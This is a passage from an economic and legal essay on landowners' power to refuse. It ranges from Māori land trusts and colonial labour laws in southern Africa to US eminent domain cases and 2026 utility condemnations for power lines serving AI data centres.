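The farmer's plot shows when an owner gains from being able to risk it. Suppose an irrigation pump would raise her harvest from 10 to 14 units a year, and a loan to buy it costs 2 a year in interest. The bank wants the plot as security. With the loan she has 12 a year instead of 10, but each year there is a chance $d$ that she defaults and loses everything. If she values future income at an interest rate of 10%, the plot without a loan is worth $10/0.1 = 100$ to her. With the loan, it is worth approximately

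$$\frac{12}{0.1 + d}$$

This is more than 100 only if $d$ is below 2%. A default every fifty years on average therefore cancels the gain from a loan that raises her income by a fifth. A ban on selling would reduce the income of a careful farmer with a reliable harvest by 2 units a year, but it would keep someone whose crops often fail from losing their plot. An owner can decline a risky loan without a ban, but at Heretaunga one chief's creditors could break up everyone else's holding.

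New Zealand also tried bans on selling, with much less lasting success than the American trust. Between 1870 and 1886, the land court made over 1.2 million acres of the North Island inalienable, so the owners could not legally sell it. Tribal leaders had requested some of these restrictions. In the 1890s, Parliament allowed the court to lift a restriction if a third of the owners asked, and in 1909 it removed the rest. The restrictions protected the land only until the government, which wanted to buy it, changed the law. Proposals to use inalienable holdings as protection against AI owners face the same risk.

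One large Māori holding avoided both the sales and the deadlock. In 1881, two sympathetic judges approved a trust for the 100,000-acre Mangatu block on the East Coast and forbade the land's sale. The trust was legally shaky because the twelve people on the title still owned the land outright. In 1893, the politician Wi Pere persuaded Parliament to pass an Act that let the owners hold the land in common, with a committee of seven to run it. The committee could make decisions that no single owner could, and the Act came before debts or sales had broken up the title. In 1894, Parliament offered other Māori owners a similar structure, but it let their committees sell land without the consent of a majority, and the Crown could still buy individual shares.

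## Taxes and land laws that supplied workers in southern Africa

Settlers in New Zealand and the United States mainly wanted land. In southern Africa, many farmers and mine owners also wanted workers, and Africans with good land could turn down a low wage. Colonial governments used taxes and land laws to make such wages harder to refuse. Employers gained from these laws even when someone else got the land.

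### How a smaller plot lowers the wage

W. Arthur Lewis's *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour* (1954) divides a poor country's economy into a capitalist sector, such as mines and plantations, and a subsistence sector, mostly family farms. People will not leave the farm for a job that pays less than they would consume at home, so the farm's output per person determines the lowest wage employers can offer. Lewis thought employers usually had to pay at least 30% above that level, partly because living in towns was expensive and partly because people disliked regimented work.

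Suppose one man can grow 10 units of food a year on the imaginary plot, or produce the equivalent of 15 working for a mine. With Lewis's 30% gap, the mine has to pay him 13 and makes 2. If a law takes half his plot, he can grow only 5, so the mine can pay him 6.5 and make 8.5. The mine gains the 6.5 units he loses in wages, even if the confiscated half lies idle. He is still better off working for the mine than refusing, so the autarky guarantee holds, but only because refusing now leaves him with 5 units instead of 10.

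Lewis concluded that capitalists have a "direct interest in holding down the productivity of the subsistence workers". A plantation owner with political influence has no reason to support teaching peasants better techniques, and may try to drive them off their land. Lewis claimed that every imperial power in modern Africa had impoverished subsistence farming by taking land, demanding forced labour or imposing taxes.

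Lewis's model assumes that employers can hire all the workers they want at the going wage. If workers are scarce, employers bid against each other and the wage in the example rises towards 15. He was thinking of crowded countries such as Egypt and India, and noted that parts of Africa were acutely short of male labour. Employers there could not rely on the market to keep wages low.

### African farmers before the land laws

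Some African farmers in the Cape Colony prospered in the late nineteenth century. Bundy, in *The Response of African Peasants in the Cape to Economic Changes, 1870-1910*, describes peasants who had savings and wagons, built dams, used better ploughing methods and earned money by transporting goods. The most successful tried to buy or lease land and hired workers themselves. One farmer near Queenstown complained that educated men wanted high wages, while he looked for the cheapest labour. Bundy argues that the state later undermined this prosperity on behalf of white employers.

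African farmers in Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, also did well from the mines, supplying most of their food before 1904 (Arrighi 1970, *Labour Supplies in Historical Perspective*). In 1903 they earned an estimated £350,000 from selling grain, livestock and other produce. By another estimate from that year, earning money through wages took about three times as much effort as earning the same amount by selling crops. People who avoided working in the mines had a good economic reason, although employers often called them lazy.

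### Taxes payable in cash

A hut tax charged a household a fixed sum for each dwelling, and a poll tax charged a fixed sum per person. Governments wanted the revenue, but these taxes could also push people into paid work.

How well a tax supplied workers depended on whether people could sell their crops. Suppose the man on the plot owes a tax worth 1 unit of food a year but cannot sell his crops. At a wage of 10 a year, he has to work for about five weeks to pay it. At a wage of 5, he has to work for about ten, so the employer gets more labour by paying less. But if he can sell his crops, he can pay the tax without taking a job. By the Rhodesian estimate, he could earn as much from about one week's work on his farm as from three weeks of wage work.

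A tax that everyone owes also doesn't make a job more attractive than farming, because workers have to pay it too. It can even drive workers away. In a question in the British Parliament (Hansard, 1908), the Irish MP Swift MacNeill suggested that Rhodesia's poll tax of 20 shillings was discouraging migrants from Blantyre, in present-day Malawi, and from Portuguese territory, because even people with years of unbroken service had to pay it.

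The effect of these taxes also depended heavily on whether officials collected them. In a debate recorded in Hansard (1903), one speaker said that large numbers of Africans had paid no taxes before the South African War of 1899–1902, but that under the British system officials would enforce them everywhere.

### The Glen Grey Act

The Cape Colony tried a tax that exempted workers. Cecil Rhodes, who was the colony's prime minister and also ran a gold-mining company, told the colony's parliament in July 1894 that young African men needed a "gentle stimulus" to make them work (*The Glen Grey Speech*). He expected nine-tenths of Africans to spend their lives in manual labour.

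The Glen Grey Act, which parliament passed within weeks, applied at first to one mainly African district in the eastern Cape. Thompson (1991) sets out its provisions in *Cecil Rhodes, the Glen Grey Act, and the Labour Question*. Every African man whom the magistrate considered capable of work owed 10 shillings a year, unless he had worked outside the district for three months that year. Three years of such work in total exempted him for life. The magistrate could also excuse men with paid jobs inside the district, but work on a man's own land did not count. Officials could sell a defaulter's belongings and, if he still failed to pay, eventually imprison him with hard labour.

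The tax was small compared with wages. Rhodes complained that western Cape farmers had to pay at least 2½ to 3 shillings a day. At that rate, a man could earn the tax in four days, so the exemption gave him little reason to work for three months. Thompson finds that the tax had almost no practical effect, and that historians have often exaggerated how many workers the Act produced. Coal mines next to Glen Grey seem to have hired few people from the district.

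The Act's rules on land could have had a larger effect over time. They divided the district into plots of four morgen, about eight and a half acres, and generally allowed each man only one. The eldest son inherited the plot, which avoided New Zealand's problem of ever-smaller shares but left younger sons without a share. Victor Sampson, a Cape politician who claimed to have thought of the inheritance rule, wanted to "force the brothers of the heir to go out and seek their living elsewhere".

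### The Natives Land Act

Africans who had too little land in a reserve could still rent from white landowners, often as sharecroppers who paid with part of the harvest. The Union of South Africa, formed in 1910 from the Cape and three other colonies, restricted such renting with its *Natives Land Act* (1913). The Act set aside about 7% of the country's land for Africans, who were roughly two-thirds of the population. The Helen Suzman Foundation's *The Natives' Land Act* (2013) explains that Africans could not buy or rent land outside these areas without permission.

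Suppose a sharecropper grows 10 units of food on a white landowner's farm and keeps half. With Lewis's 30% gap, he would want 6.5 units to do the same work for a wage. The landowner would then keep only 3.5 instead of 5, so he prefers sharecropping. Now suppose a law bans sharecropping everywhere, and the man could grow only 3 units in a crowded reserve. He will work for 3.9, which leaves the landowner 6.1. Landowners therefore gain from the ban, even though each of them preferred sharecropping before it, but only if the ban applies to their neighbours too.

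Some white farmers welcomed the Act for this reason. Rich (1976) quotes a prediction in a farming journal that the Act would clear many Africans off white-owned farms, with the rest "simply being allowed to work in return for a wage".

Later governments made it harder to leave an employer. South African History Online's *Intervention from Above* describes how they applied the nineteenth-century Masters and Servants laws to farm labour contracts, tightened taxes on tenants and required passes for travel in rural areas. From 1930, they also restricted farm workers from moving to towns. Workers lost the option of taking a better job as well as that of farming for themselves.

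### Why Rhodesian wages stayed low

The British South Africa Company, founded by Rhodes, ran Southern Rhodesia until 1923. Machingaidze's *Company Rule and Agricultural Development* argues that from 1890 the company disregarded African land rights and treated the land as its own commercial asset, to sell to settlers on easy terms. Most Africans stayed on their ancestral land at first, so losing legal ownership did not immediately reduce what they could grow.

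The economist William Barber later used Lewis's model to explain how Rhodesia got its workers. He assumed that half the men could leave their villages at any time without reducing the harvest. Employers could therefore hire more people without raising wages until the late 1940s, when they ran short of spare labour.

Arrighi found nearly the opposite. Labour was short in 1896–1903, 1905–11 and 1916–19, and men who were supposedly spare helped with planting and harvesting, looked after cattle, made tools and settled disputes. Real wages rose markedly during the first of these shortages, but after a financial crisis in 1903 employers organised to stop competing for workers. Real wages were lower in 1922 than in 1904, despite fifteen years in which labour had mostly been scarce. Arrighi argues that employers relied on political pressure because they would not raise wages to attract workers.

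Keyter (1977), in *'Underdevelopment' and Cheap Labour Supplies in Southern Rhodesia, 1923-1953*, summarises the pressures in Arrighi's account. African farmers had to move to poorer land, crop prices fell, and the government protected white farmers from African competition. Africans also owed a poll tax and fees for dipping their cattle against ticks. Each of these pressures made farming less attractive compared with a job.

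Arrighi's employment data fit this explanation. Real wages rose at similar rates in 1904–11 and 1922–26, but the share of African men in paid work rose much more in the later period. Less rewarding farming would produce this pattern, although men might also have wanted more of the goods that money could buy. The wage and price figures are patchy, so they show the direction of change better than its size. Clarke (1976) thinks Arrighi largely succeeds in showing that politics was crucial, but finds his criticism of Lewis's theory incomplete.

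### How much policy explains

Mosley, in *The Settler Economies*, doubts that African farming declined and wages stagnated as much as these accounts suggest. He studies Kenya and Southern Rhodesia between 1900 and 1963. He objects that historians had often inferred what happened to the economy from descriptions of government policy and officials' testimony, and he instead compiled statistics on crops, cattle and wages. Mosley accepts that settler governments restricted African farmers, but laws meant to impoverish people may fail. He acknowledges that his own figures are often poor. Some of the disagreement may be about dates, because Arrighi agrees that real wages rose in the 1950s.

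Whites Writing Whiteness' *'Natives' Land Act, 1913* argues that the Natives Land Act recognised a loss of land already under way. The government could also grant exceptions, and the number of African landowners rose considerably after 1918. The 7% figure overstates how much the Act itself changed in 1913, though it is a fair measure of how little land Africans could count on.

Population growth would have made land scarcer even without a new law. Rhodes told parliament that the Transkei, a large African territory in the eastern Cape, had about 600,000 people and would have twice as many in twenty years. But growth does more damage when people cannot buy or rent land elsewhere. If a law halves the land a group can use and its population then doubles, a family that once grew 10 units has land for only 2.5. Either change alone would have left the family with 5, so it makes little sense to blame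 the loss on only one of them.

Disease also ruined many farmers. Rinderpest, a cattle plague, spread through southern Africa in 1896–97 and killed most of the cattle in many districts, including the oxen that pulled ploughs and wagons. These losses must have forced some people to look for paid work. In Southern Rhodesia, though, African farmers were still selling food to the mines in 1903, so the plague alone cannot explain why they later lost that market.

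The evidence is strong that employers and politicians wanted land law to supply workers, because some of them said so openly. The evidence on how many workers each law supplied is weaker, but the Glen Grey labour tax seems to have supplied very few.

### Why employers left workers some land

Rhodes did not want to take all the land. The Afrikaner Bond, a party of white farmers whose support he needed, wanted its members to be allowed to buy plots in Glen Grey. Thompson explains that Rhodes preferred to keep such districts as "reservoirs of labour", so the Act required the government's consent for sales. In his speech, Rhodes also rejected driving Africans out of the areas they occupied, calling them "our future labourers".

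Employers also saved money when workers' families could grow some of their own food. Arrighi found that Rhodesian employers set wages to support a single man, with a small margin for his family's most urgent cash needs, while the family stayed in the countryside. *The Southern Africa Paradigm Revisited* (2010) explains that Arrighi and the sociologist Harold Wolpe saw this as a subsidy from African farming to employers. If a family needs 8 units of food and can grow 3, the employer can pay wages that cover only the other 5. If the family loses all its land, the employer has to cover all 8 or the workers' children go hungry. An employer who needs workers for decades therefore wants their land to yield some food, but too little to live on.

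Employers' need for workers gave Africans some protection that a buyer interested only in land or energy would not have given them. An AI firm that can do all its work with machines doesn't need to preserve a supply of future workers, and it pays no wages that a farmer's crops could help keep low. If it can take her land at little expense, it gains nothing by leaving her part of it to live on.

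## Compulsory purchase and what compensation leaves out

Colonial governments could often take land while paying little or nothing for it. The Fifth Amendment to the United States Constitution sets a higher standard: "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation". It limits eminent domain, called compulsory purchase in Britain, which is the power to take private property if the owner is paid for it. Governments commonly delegate this power to private firms such as electricity and water companies, as Walayat (2026) explains in *When can a power company take your land for data center infrastructure?*

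The autarky guarantee depends on the owner's freedom to refuse a trade. If she is forced to sell, being paid is better than having her property taken without payment, but she may still be worse off than if everyone had left her alone.

### Consent and court-set prices

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes two ways the law can protect what someone owns. Under a property rule, a buyer can get the property only at a price the owner accepts. Under a liability rule, someone can take the property by paying a value that a court or other public body sets, even if the owner would have asked for more. The same house can fall under both rules, because a neighbour needs the owner's consent to buy it and the government does not.

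Suppose the farmer has built a house on the plot and has friends nearby. Before she settled there, she would have leased the plot for anything above the 10 units of food it grows each year. Leasing it now would also mean losing her home and moving away from her friends, so she would refuse any rent below 30. Farmers with better equipment pay 12 a year for similar land, so a court that bases compensation on market rent would award her 12 a year, 18 less than the lowest rent she would accept.

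Her income has risen from 10 to 12, so it would not show the loss. But whether the guarantee holds depends on how the owner herself values each life, and she would have chosen to stay.

If an AI firm values the plot at 100, it can take the land for 12 and gain 88 a year. If the farmer could refuse, she would receive at least 30, and perhaps far more if other firms were bidding. A firm that values the plot at only 20 would also take it. It would gain 8 and she would lose 18, so together they would be 10 worse off.

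*Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986) describes the attraction of a court-set price as getting property to whoever values it most, as a well-working market would, without a costly negotiation. This fits the case of the first firm, which gets the plot under either rule, although the farmer gets a much worse price. It doesn't fit the case of the second firm, because the farmer values the plot more than that firm does.

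Eminent domain also affects owners who never go to court. In the earlier example, the AI firm preferred seizure to a lease whenever taking the plot cost less than the rent. Under eminent domain, taking the plot costs the court's price plus legal fees. If those are 12 and 3 a year, the firm will never pay more than 15 in rent. The farmer might sign a lease at 13 to avoid a fight she expects to lose, and the lease would be recorded as voluntary even though she was forced into it.

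### Why governments have the power

The main argument for eminent domain is that one owner can block a project worth far more than her land. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a tract divided among 1,000 owners who each value their parcel at $8,000. A nearby town of 100,000 people wants the tract for a park worth $100 to each resident. The park would be worth $10 million to the town, and the land is worth $8 million to its owners. But if 100 owners demand $30,000 each and the rest accept $8,000, the total price rises to $10.2 million and the town gives up. Each owner has a reason to exaggerate, since the others might settle for less and leave her more of the $2 million gain.

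Townspeople, by contrast, have an incentive to claim they don't care about the park, in the hope that others will pay for it. A government can avoid both problems by taking the land at a set price and taxing everyone who benefits.

Holdouts are especially damaging to a project that has to follow a route. Suppose a power line would be worth 1,000 a year and has to cross 20 plots, whose owners would each accept 30 a year. The line is worth building, since the leases would cost 600 a year in total. But once the company has signed 19 leases, it can't earn the 1,000 without the last plot, so that owner could demand almost all of it. The other owners can foresee this and will wait to be last. The Michigan Supreme Court's *County of Wayne v. Hathcock* (2004) gives the example of a railway held up by a landowner who wants fifty times the land's appraised value, while the neighbours hear of it and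 raise their own prices.

Calabresi and Melamed consider an owner who asks $12,000 for a parcel when his neighbours have sold identical ones for $10,000. A court cannot easily tell whether he is holding out for more money or is really attached to the place. Calabresi and Melamed accept that eminent domain may "grossly undervalue" the parcel compared with the price at which he would willingly sell, but think a court-set price can still be better than no deal.

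Whether compulsory purchase is necessary depends on the project. A company that wants an office park can look elsewhere if one owner asks too much, and developers can buy land secretly or make offers that depend on everyone selling. Even a power line can sometimes go around a plot, and then the cost of the detour limits what the owner can demand. The argument for compulsory purchase is strongest where there is only one practical route, and much weaker when the land is for an ordinary business.

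### Homes for an office park in New London

The best-known American case on taking land for business is the Supreme Court's *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005). In 1998, New London, Connecticut, had just under 24,000 residents and an unemployment rate nearly twice the state's. That year the drug company Pfizer announced a $300 million research centre next to the Fort Trumbull neighbourhood. In 2000 the city approved a plan for 90 acres there, with a hotel, offices, shops, marinas and about 80 new homes, and expected it to create more than 1,000 jobs.

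The city gave a private non-profit company, the New London Development Corporation, the power to take property in the city's name. The company bought most of the land by agreement, but nine owners of 15 properties refused to sell. Susette Kelo had improved her house and valued its view of the water. Wilhelmina Dery had lived in hers since her birth in 1918. Nobody claimed that the houses were in poor condition. According to the dissent, the owners objected to giving up their homes for other people's private use; they were not seeking more money and did not oppose new development in the area.

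The owners lost by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that the Court had long read "public use" to mean "public purpose", and that economic development qualified. He said a city could not take one person's property merely to benefit another, or use a public purpose as a pretext. But New London had adopted a carefully considered plan before it knew who most of the private beneficiaries would be. The owners had asked the Court at least to require a "reasonable certainty" that the promised benefits would arrive. Stevens refused, reasoning that judges should not second-guess such plans and that waiting for proof would delay many of them.

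Justice Sandra Day O'Connor replied that almost any lawful use of property brings some benefit to the public, so the majority's test excluded hardly anything. A state could now replace "any farm with a factory". She expected the winners to be people with political influence, including large companies. Justice Clarence Thomas added that poor communities were the least likely to put their land to its most valuable use and the least able to defend it politically. Both concerns apply to the farmer, whose 10 units of food will never look like the best use of land that a firm values at 100. The majority's safeguards would help her if officials were plainly favouring one firm, but not if taking her land were part of a sincere plan for growth.

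The case decided only whether New London could take the houses. Stevens called the fairness of compensation an important question but said it was not before the Court. Thomas thought no payment could make up for what a home means to its owner or for the indignity of losing it.

According to Walayat, the redevelopment never happened and Pfizer eventually left New London. This illustrates the risk of not requiring reasonable certainty that the public will benefit, since the owners were certain to lose for the sake of a gain that was only forecast. One failure does not prove that such projects usually fail.

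Forced transfers at a price set by a court can also give land to people who have none, as happened in one of the precedents behind *Kelo*. In Hawaii in the 1960s, 72 private landowners held 47% of the state's land, and many residents could only lease the ground under their homes. The state passed a law that transferred land from landlords to tenants for compensation, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in 1984.

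### A car factory in Detroit

Michigan had allowed a much larger taking 24 years before *Kelo*. In 1981, the state's supreme court let Detroit clear a neighbourhood known as Poletown for a General Motors car factory, on the grounds that the factory would help the economy. The city displaced more than 4,200 people, according to *Overcoming Poletown* (Somin, 2004). The Mackinac Center, which campaigned against the decision, says the city took 1,300 homes, 140 businesses, six churches and a hospital.

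The city and General Motors had promised about 6,150 jobs, but the company had no legal duty to provide them. The factory opened two years late and employed no more than 2,500 people in 1988 and only 3,600 ten years later. Somin suggests courts may avoid making such promises binding because that could force a company to run its business badly, for example by giving up labour-saving machinery. He thinks this is a reason not to allow such takings at all.

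Preparing the site cost the public more than $200 million, and General Motors paid $8 million for it. Federal and state governments supplied about $180 million of the original budget, roughly half of it as loans. Because they covered much of the initial cost, taking the land for the project was more attractive to Detroit than if the city had paid for everything itself.

Somin, who had co-written a brief asking the court to overrule the decision, argues that the project may have destroyed more jobs than it created. If it removed 600 businesses with slightly more than four workers each, they would have employed as many people as the factory did in 1988. But he acknowledges that other sources count only about 140 to 160 businesses. If there were 140, each would have needed about 17 or 18 workers to match the factory, and some of the businesses moved elsewhere in the city. His claim is possible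 but unproven, while the shortfall in jobs at the factory is much better established.

The Michigan Supreme Court unanimously overruled *Poletown* in *Hathcock*. Wayne County wanted 1,300 acres next to Detroit's main airport for a business and technology park, which it expected to bring 30,000 jobs and $350 million in tax revenue. After buying more than 1,000 acres, the county decided to use eminent domain and made offers for the last 46 parcels. The owners of 27 parcels accepted, and the dispute over the other 19 went to court.

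The judges held that Michigan's constitution lets the state take land for a private company in only three situations. In the first, the project, such as a railway or gas line, could not exist unless the government assembled the land. In the second, the public keeps control over how the company uses the property. In the third, the reason for the taking lies in the land itself, as when a city clears dangerous slums and later sells the site. The business park met none of these conditions. Developers had built office parks and shopping centres across the country without eminent domain, and the park's buyers would be free to pursue their own profits.

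*Hathcock* restored owners' power to veto the taking of their land for an ordinary business. It left that veto weakest against pipelines, railways and other routes, where the holdout problem is worst.

### What the state reforms changed

*Kelo* set a minimum level of protection for owners and left states free to add more. After a public backlash, 45 states passed reform laws, according to Walayat. The supreme courts of Michigan, Ohio and Oklahoma have also interpreted their state constitutions to forbid takings that give land to a private party purely for economic development.

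The number of laws overstates the change. Many ban takings for economic development but still allow them in "blighted" areas, and a loose definition of blight can cover almost any neighbourhood. Somin had warned before *Kelo* that such exceptions could bring back economic development takings under a new name. In *The Limits of Backlash*, his 2009 review of the reforms, he judged that most of the new laws would be ineffective.

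Most of the argument after *Kelo* was about which purposes justify a taking. Courts still generally let utilities take land, including for power lines to data centres, so a stricter definition of economic development does not help an owner whose land lies on an approved route. That owner usually still receives the market price.

### What owners receive

In principle, just compensation normally means fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Patricia Munch (1976) studied land that Chicago acquired for urban renewal and found that owners of expensive properties tended to receive more than market value, and owners of cheap ones less. Legal costs are one plausible explanation. A lawyer who costs $5,000 and raises the award by 10% would be worth hiring for a $100,000 property but not for a $20,000 one.

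Yun-chien Chang (2010) examined settlements in New York City between 1990 and 2002. Most owners received less than the estimated market value, though a sizeable minority received more. Both studies had to estimate market values, so errors in those estimates could explain some of the spread. The findings are still a reason to doubt that owners reliably receive even the market price.

Neither study measures the farmer's missing 18, because both compare payments with market value. Somin cites the legal scholar Thomas Merrill's argument that most owners value their property at more than it would sell for. This makes sense, because owners who would rather have the money have often sold already. Some stay only to avoid the trouble of moving, but that trouble is also a loss to them when they have to leave.

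Poletown's residents received better terms than people displaced by Detroit's earlier clearances, but the payments often didn't cover the cost of a replacement home. Business owners got nothing for the goodwill they had built up with customers, and nobody was paid for the loss of the community. A family that loses one house to a road can move a few streets away and keep the same friends, shops and church. When a city takes the whole neighbourhood, the family loses these too, and the market price of its house doesn't include them.

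### When a regulation counts as a taking

A government can also reduce the value of land without acquiring it, and it usually owes the owner nothing. In *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), the Supreme Court allowed the city to block an office tower above Grand Central Terminal, a protected landmark, without paying the terminal's owner. The Court weighed the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing and the character of the government's action. It set a firmer rule in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), after South Carolina barred a developer from building on two beachfront lots. Under that rule, a regulation that removes all economically valuable use of land requires compensation, unless existing property or nuisance law already prohibited that use.

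If a new law forbade the farmer to lease her plot to data centres, she would lose the chance of a rent near 100 but could still grow 10 units of food, so she would be no worse off than under autarky. A law that halved her harvest would leave her worse off, but it might not count as a taking under *Penn Central*, since the plot would keep some of its value. *Lucas* would protect her mainly if the law left her with no valuable use of the plot.

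### Paying more than the market price

The simplest remedy is a fixed bonus. In 2006, Michigan voters amended the state constitution to require at least 125% of market value when the government takes someone's main home. Missouri passed a law the same year that awards 150% for some property a family has owned for at least 50 years. For the farmer's plot, these rates would pay 15 or 18 instead of 12. She would need 250% to reach 30, while a neighbour who was happy to leave for 12 would receive a windfall. A fixed bonus reduces the average loss, but it gives both owners the same percentage however much they value their land.

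Owners could instead name their own price in advance and be taxed on it, which would make exaggerating expensive. If the tax were 10% of the declared rent, the farmer would pay 3 of the 10 units she harvests each year to protect a value of 30. She could declare 12 and pay only 1.2, but then anyone with the power to take the plot could do so for 12. The tax would be hardest on people who love their land but earn little from it.

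Michael Heller and Roderick Hills proposed in 2008 that neighbours vote on whether to sell their land together. One owner could no longer block the sale, but the group could refuse a bad offer and bargain for a share of the gain. If the 20 owners on the power line's route did this, they might get 800 of the 1,000 it is worth, or 40 each. That is 10 more than the minimum most of them would have accepted. An owner who would have refused anything below 60 could still lose 20 a year if her neighbours outvoted her.

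## Power lines for AI data centres in the United States

AI systems run in data centres, which are large buildings full of computers. Data centres used more than 4% of American electricity in 2024 (Walayat 2026, *Power companies are using eminent domain to seize land for data centers*). Supplying new ones often requires running high-voltage lines across land whose owners don't want them. If an owner refuses, a power company can generally use eminent domain to condemn the land. The company usually wants an easement instead of the whole property. The owner keeps the title, but the company gains a permanent right to put up towers, clear trees and send in crews, and it can forbid the owner to build under the lines.

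### A 35-mile line near Atlanta

Georgia Power, the state's largest electricity company, plans a 500-kilovolt line from a substation in Fayette County, through Fulton and Coweta counties, to its Wansley power plant in Heard County. Land clearing is due to start in early 2027 and the line is due to be complete by mid-2028, according to Georgia Power's *Ashley Park* project page. Early in 2026, WSB-TV's *New Georgia Power lines could affect hundreds of properties* reported that the line would affect over 330 private properties, including 21 homes. By May the company needed 29 homes, according to WSB-TV's *As power grid expands to meet demands, some Georgians forced to sell*.

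The company says it isn't building the line for any specific customer. But it has estimated that 70–80% of the power will serve data centres, according to CBS News' *Georgia family says they're forced to sell home*. In December 2025 it agreed with the state's regulator to add nearly 10,000 megawatts of generating capacity, about 80% of it for data centres, according to Hong's *‘My childhood home is being taken’* (2026). The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The data center boom is transforming Georgia* (2026) reports that Georgia Power supplies electricity to QTS, which owns one of the largest campuses near the route, and that QTS has leased its first building there to Microsoft for an AI project.

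Georgia Power's plans for new power lines have also grown quickly. *Georgia Power has a massive plan for new power lines*, an article in The Macon Melody, cites Bob Sherrier, a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center, as saying that the company's 2022 plan included 50 miles of new high-voltage routes over ten years. The 2025 plan has 1,065 miles. The company points out that people are also moving to Georgia, but the state's population was already growing at the same pace under the 2022 plan.

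Georgia Power says it opens negotiations at 125% of a property's appraised value. Cynthia Van Epps, who expects the new line to run about 12 feet from her bedroom window, called her offer a "lowball". She wants enough to buy a similar home in a similar place, and says hers was never for sale. Rachael Maszk and her husband bought two acres because of the woods behind the house. They would keep the house, but they would lose the woods to an easement the company wants over about a third of their land.

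More than 20 of the 29 households had reached agreements by May. Ansley Brown, whose mother was still negotiating, posted a video about losing her childhood home. The video drew more than 3.7 million views. A congressman then arranged a meeting with the company, and by late July the company had reached a deal with her mother on undisclosed terms.

### Why few condemnations do not mean willing sales

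Georgia Power says it condemns land in less than 1% of its acquisitions and calls the rest voluntary. It told Hong that it had used eminent domain five times in the past year, never on a home. The two figures imply more than 500 acquisitions a year. These include easements as well as whole properties, so the overall condemnation rate is weak evidence about the 29 households.

The rate is also a poor measure of consent because landowners who sign know what may happen if they refuse. According to The Advance, a Georgia newspaper, a lawyer warned landowners that saying no "may not necessarily accomplish what you want", because the company can sue for the land.

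The farmer who wanted at least 30 for her plot would get only 12 from a court, or 10 if the case cost her 2. So she will accept an offer of 15, which is 125% of the court's figure. If a hundred owners along a route were in her position, all would sign for half of what they wanted. The condemnation rate would then be zero, just as it would be if all hundred had been happy to leave for 12.

The rate mostly reflects how often the two sides disagree about what a court would do. An owner who expects an award of 20 will turn down an offer of 15 and go to trial. If the law made the outcome more predictable, fewer cases would reach court and the rate would fall, even though owners would be no freer to refuse. Measuring consent would require finding out how many owners would have accepted the same offer from a company that could not condemn their land.

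Some landowners would probably have sold without the threat of condemnation. In a complaint to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2026), a family near the Georgia line alleges that the company bought out their neighbours but not them, and asks for the same deal. Three lawyers had declined to help because the family had no formal letter threatening eminent domain. In Colorado, a farming family sold the utility Xcel Energy about 90 acres for a substation in 2022 for $585,000, or $6,500 an acre. HPPR's *A judge told Xcel it couldn’t condemn a farmer’s land* (2026) describes the family as keen on wind power but opposed to the route Xcel later wanted for another line. The low condemnation rate therefore doesn't show that most sellers were unwilling, either.

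### What delay is worth to an owner

A company in a hurry may pay well above what a court would award. The firm that would pay the farmer at most 15 to avoid a court case would pay up to 35 if waiting for the case to finish cost it another 20. The farmer could then get more than the 30 she wanted, and might sell willingly.

Offers sometimes rise sharply, but a higher price doesn't always persuade the landowner. In Pennsylvania, the utility PPL wants to run a 12-mile line with 240-foot towers through Sugarloaf, partly over John Zola's 40 acres of orchards and meadows. Levy (2026), in *It's not just data centers*, reports that the offer to Zola rose from $17,000 to $85,000. He said no amount would be enough, since the line would pass perhaps 100 feet from where his grandchildren sleep.

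Owners lose much of this leverage if construction can start before the case ends. Alabama Power raised its offers to landowner Fenn Church from $80,000 to $194,000 for a line meant to serve general growth. In September 2026, a judge temporarily barred the company from his land. The company had filed its case before Church received the final offers, and the judge thought Church was likely to succeed (Energy News Beat, *A Judge Questioned Alabama Power’s Route Across a Shelby County Landowner’s Property*, 2026). The state's supreme court suspended the order on 21 October. The company says it may enter the land during the case because it has deposited the compensation and an $850,870 bond, according to a local report in PJ Media's *The Power Company Seized His Land and Destroyed His Oaks* (2026).

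Ohio currently makes utilities wait until the court case is over before they begin work. WVXU's *Ohio farm group* (2026) reports that a draft bill would let some utilities deposit an independent appraiser's estimate and begin work while the owner disputes the price. The Ohio Business Roundtable, a trade group that supports the idea, says 45 other states have similar systems. The Ohio Farm Bureau replies that those states often protect farmland better. In the farmer's case, the change would remove the 20 that delay costs the firm, so its highest offer would fall from 35 to 15 even if the court's award stayed the same.

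News 5 Cleveland's *Leaked bill could allow Ohio data centers to seize land* quotes wording that would let certified builders of transmission lines and gas pipelines seize land. The article's title goes further than that wording, but an owner could still lose land to a line that mainly serves a data centre.

### Who takes the land and who uses the power

The companies seeking land are mostly utilities and specialist line builders, while technology companies use much of the electricity.

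| Line | Who wants the land | Why | Stage of the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashley Park–Wansley, Georgia | Georgia Power | Growth, mainly in data centres | Most affected households had settled by May 2026 |
| Piedmont, Maryland | PSEG, a New Jersey company | Data-centre demand and power plant closures | Awaiting state approval; courts have allowed surveys |
| Sugarloaf, Pennsylvania | PPL | Growth led by Amazon and other data-centre developers | Owners were weighing offers in March 2026 |
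| Mount Olive–Sarepta, Louisiana | Entergy | Meta's data centre and other demand | Entergy sued owners in October 2026 |
| Wanapum–Quincy, Washington | Grant County's public utility | Data centres and other customers | A judge allowed condemnation; owners have appealed |

In August 2026, a judge in Washington state ruled that a utility could take land for a power line to Quincy, a town with dozens of data-centre buildings. Kim, in *WA utility can take land for data center power lines, judge rules*, reports that the judge let the case proceed without deciding whether the utility had followed the state's negotiation and appraisal rules. The judge said that breaking those rules would not invalidate the condemnation.

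The line crosses 112 parcels, including 34 homes. The utility had considered two routes that would have affected fewer than 10 homes, but said permits for them would take longer. It put the value of finishing sooner at "hundreds of thousands to potentially millions of dollars" a month. These alternatives weaken the utility's case for compulsory purchase. The utility's policy is to offer only 25% of market value for easements beside roads and 40% for easements across open country. It offered one family $2,415 for about a third of an acre of front lawn.

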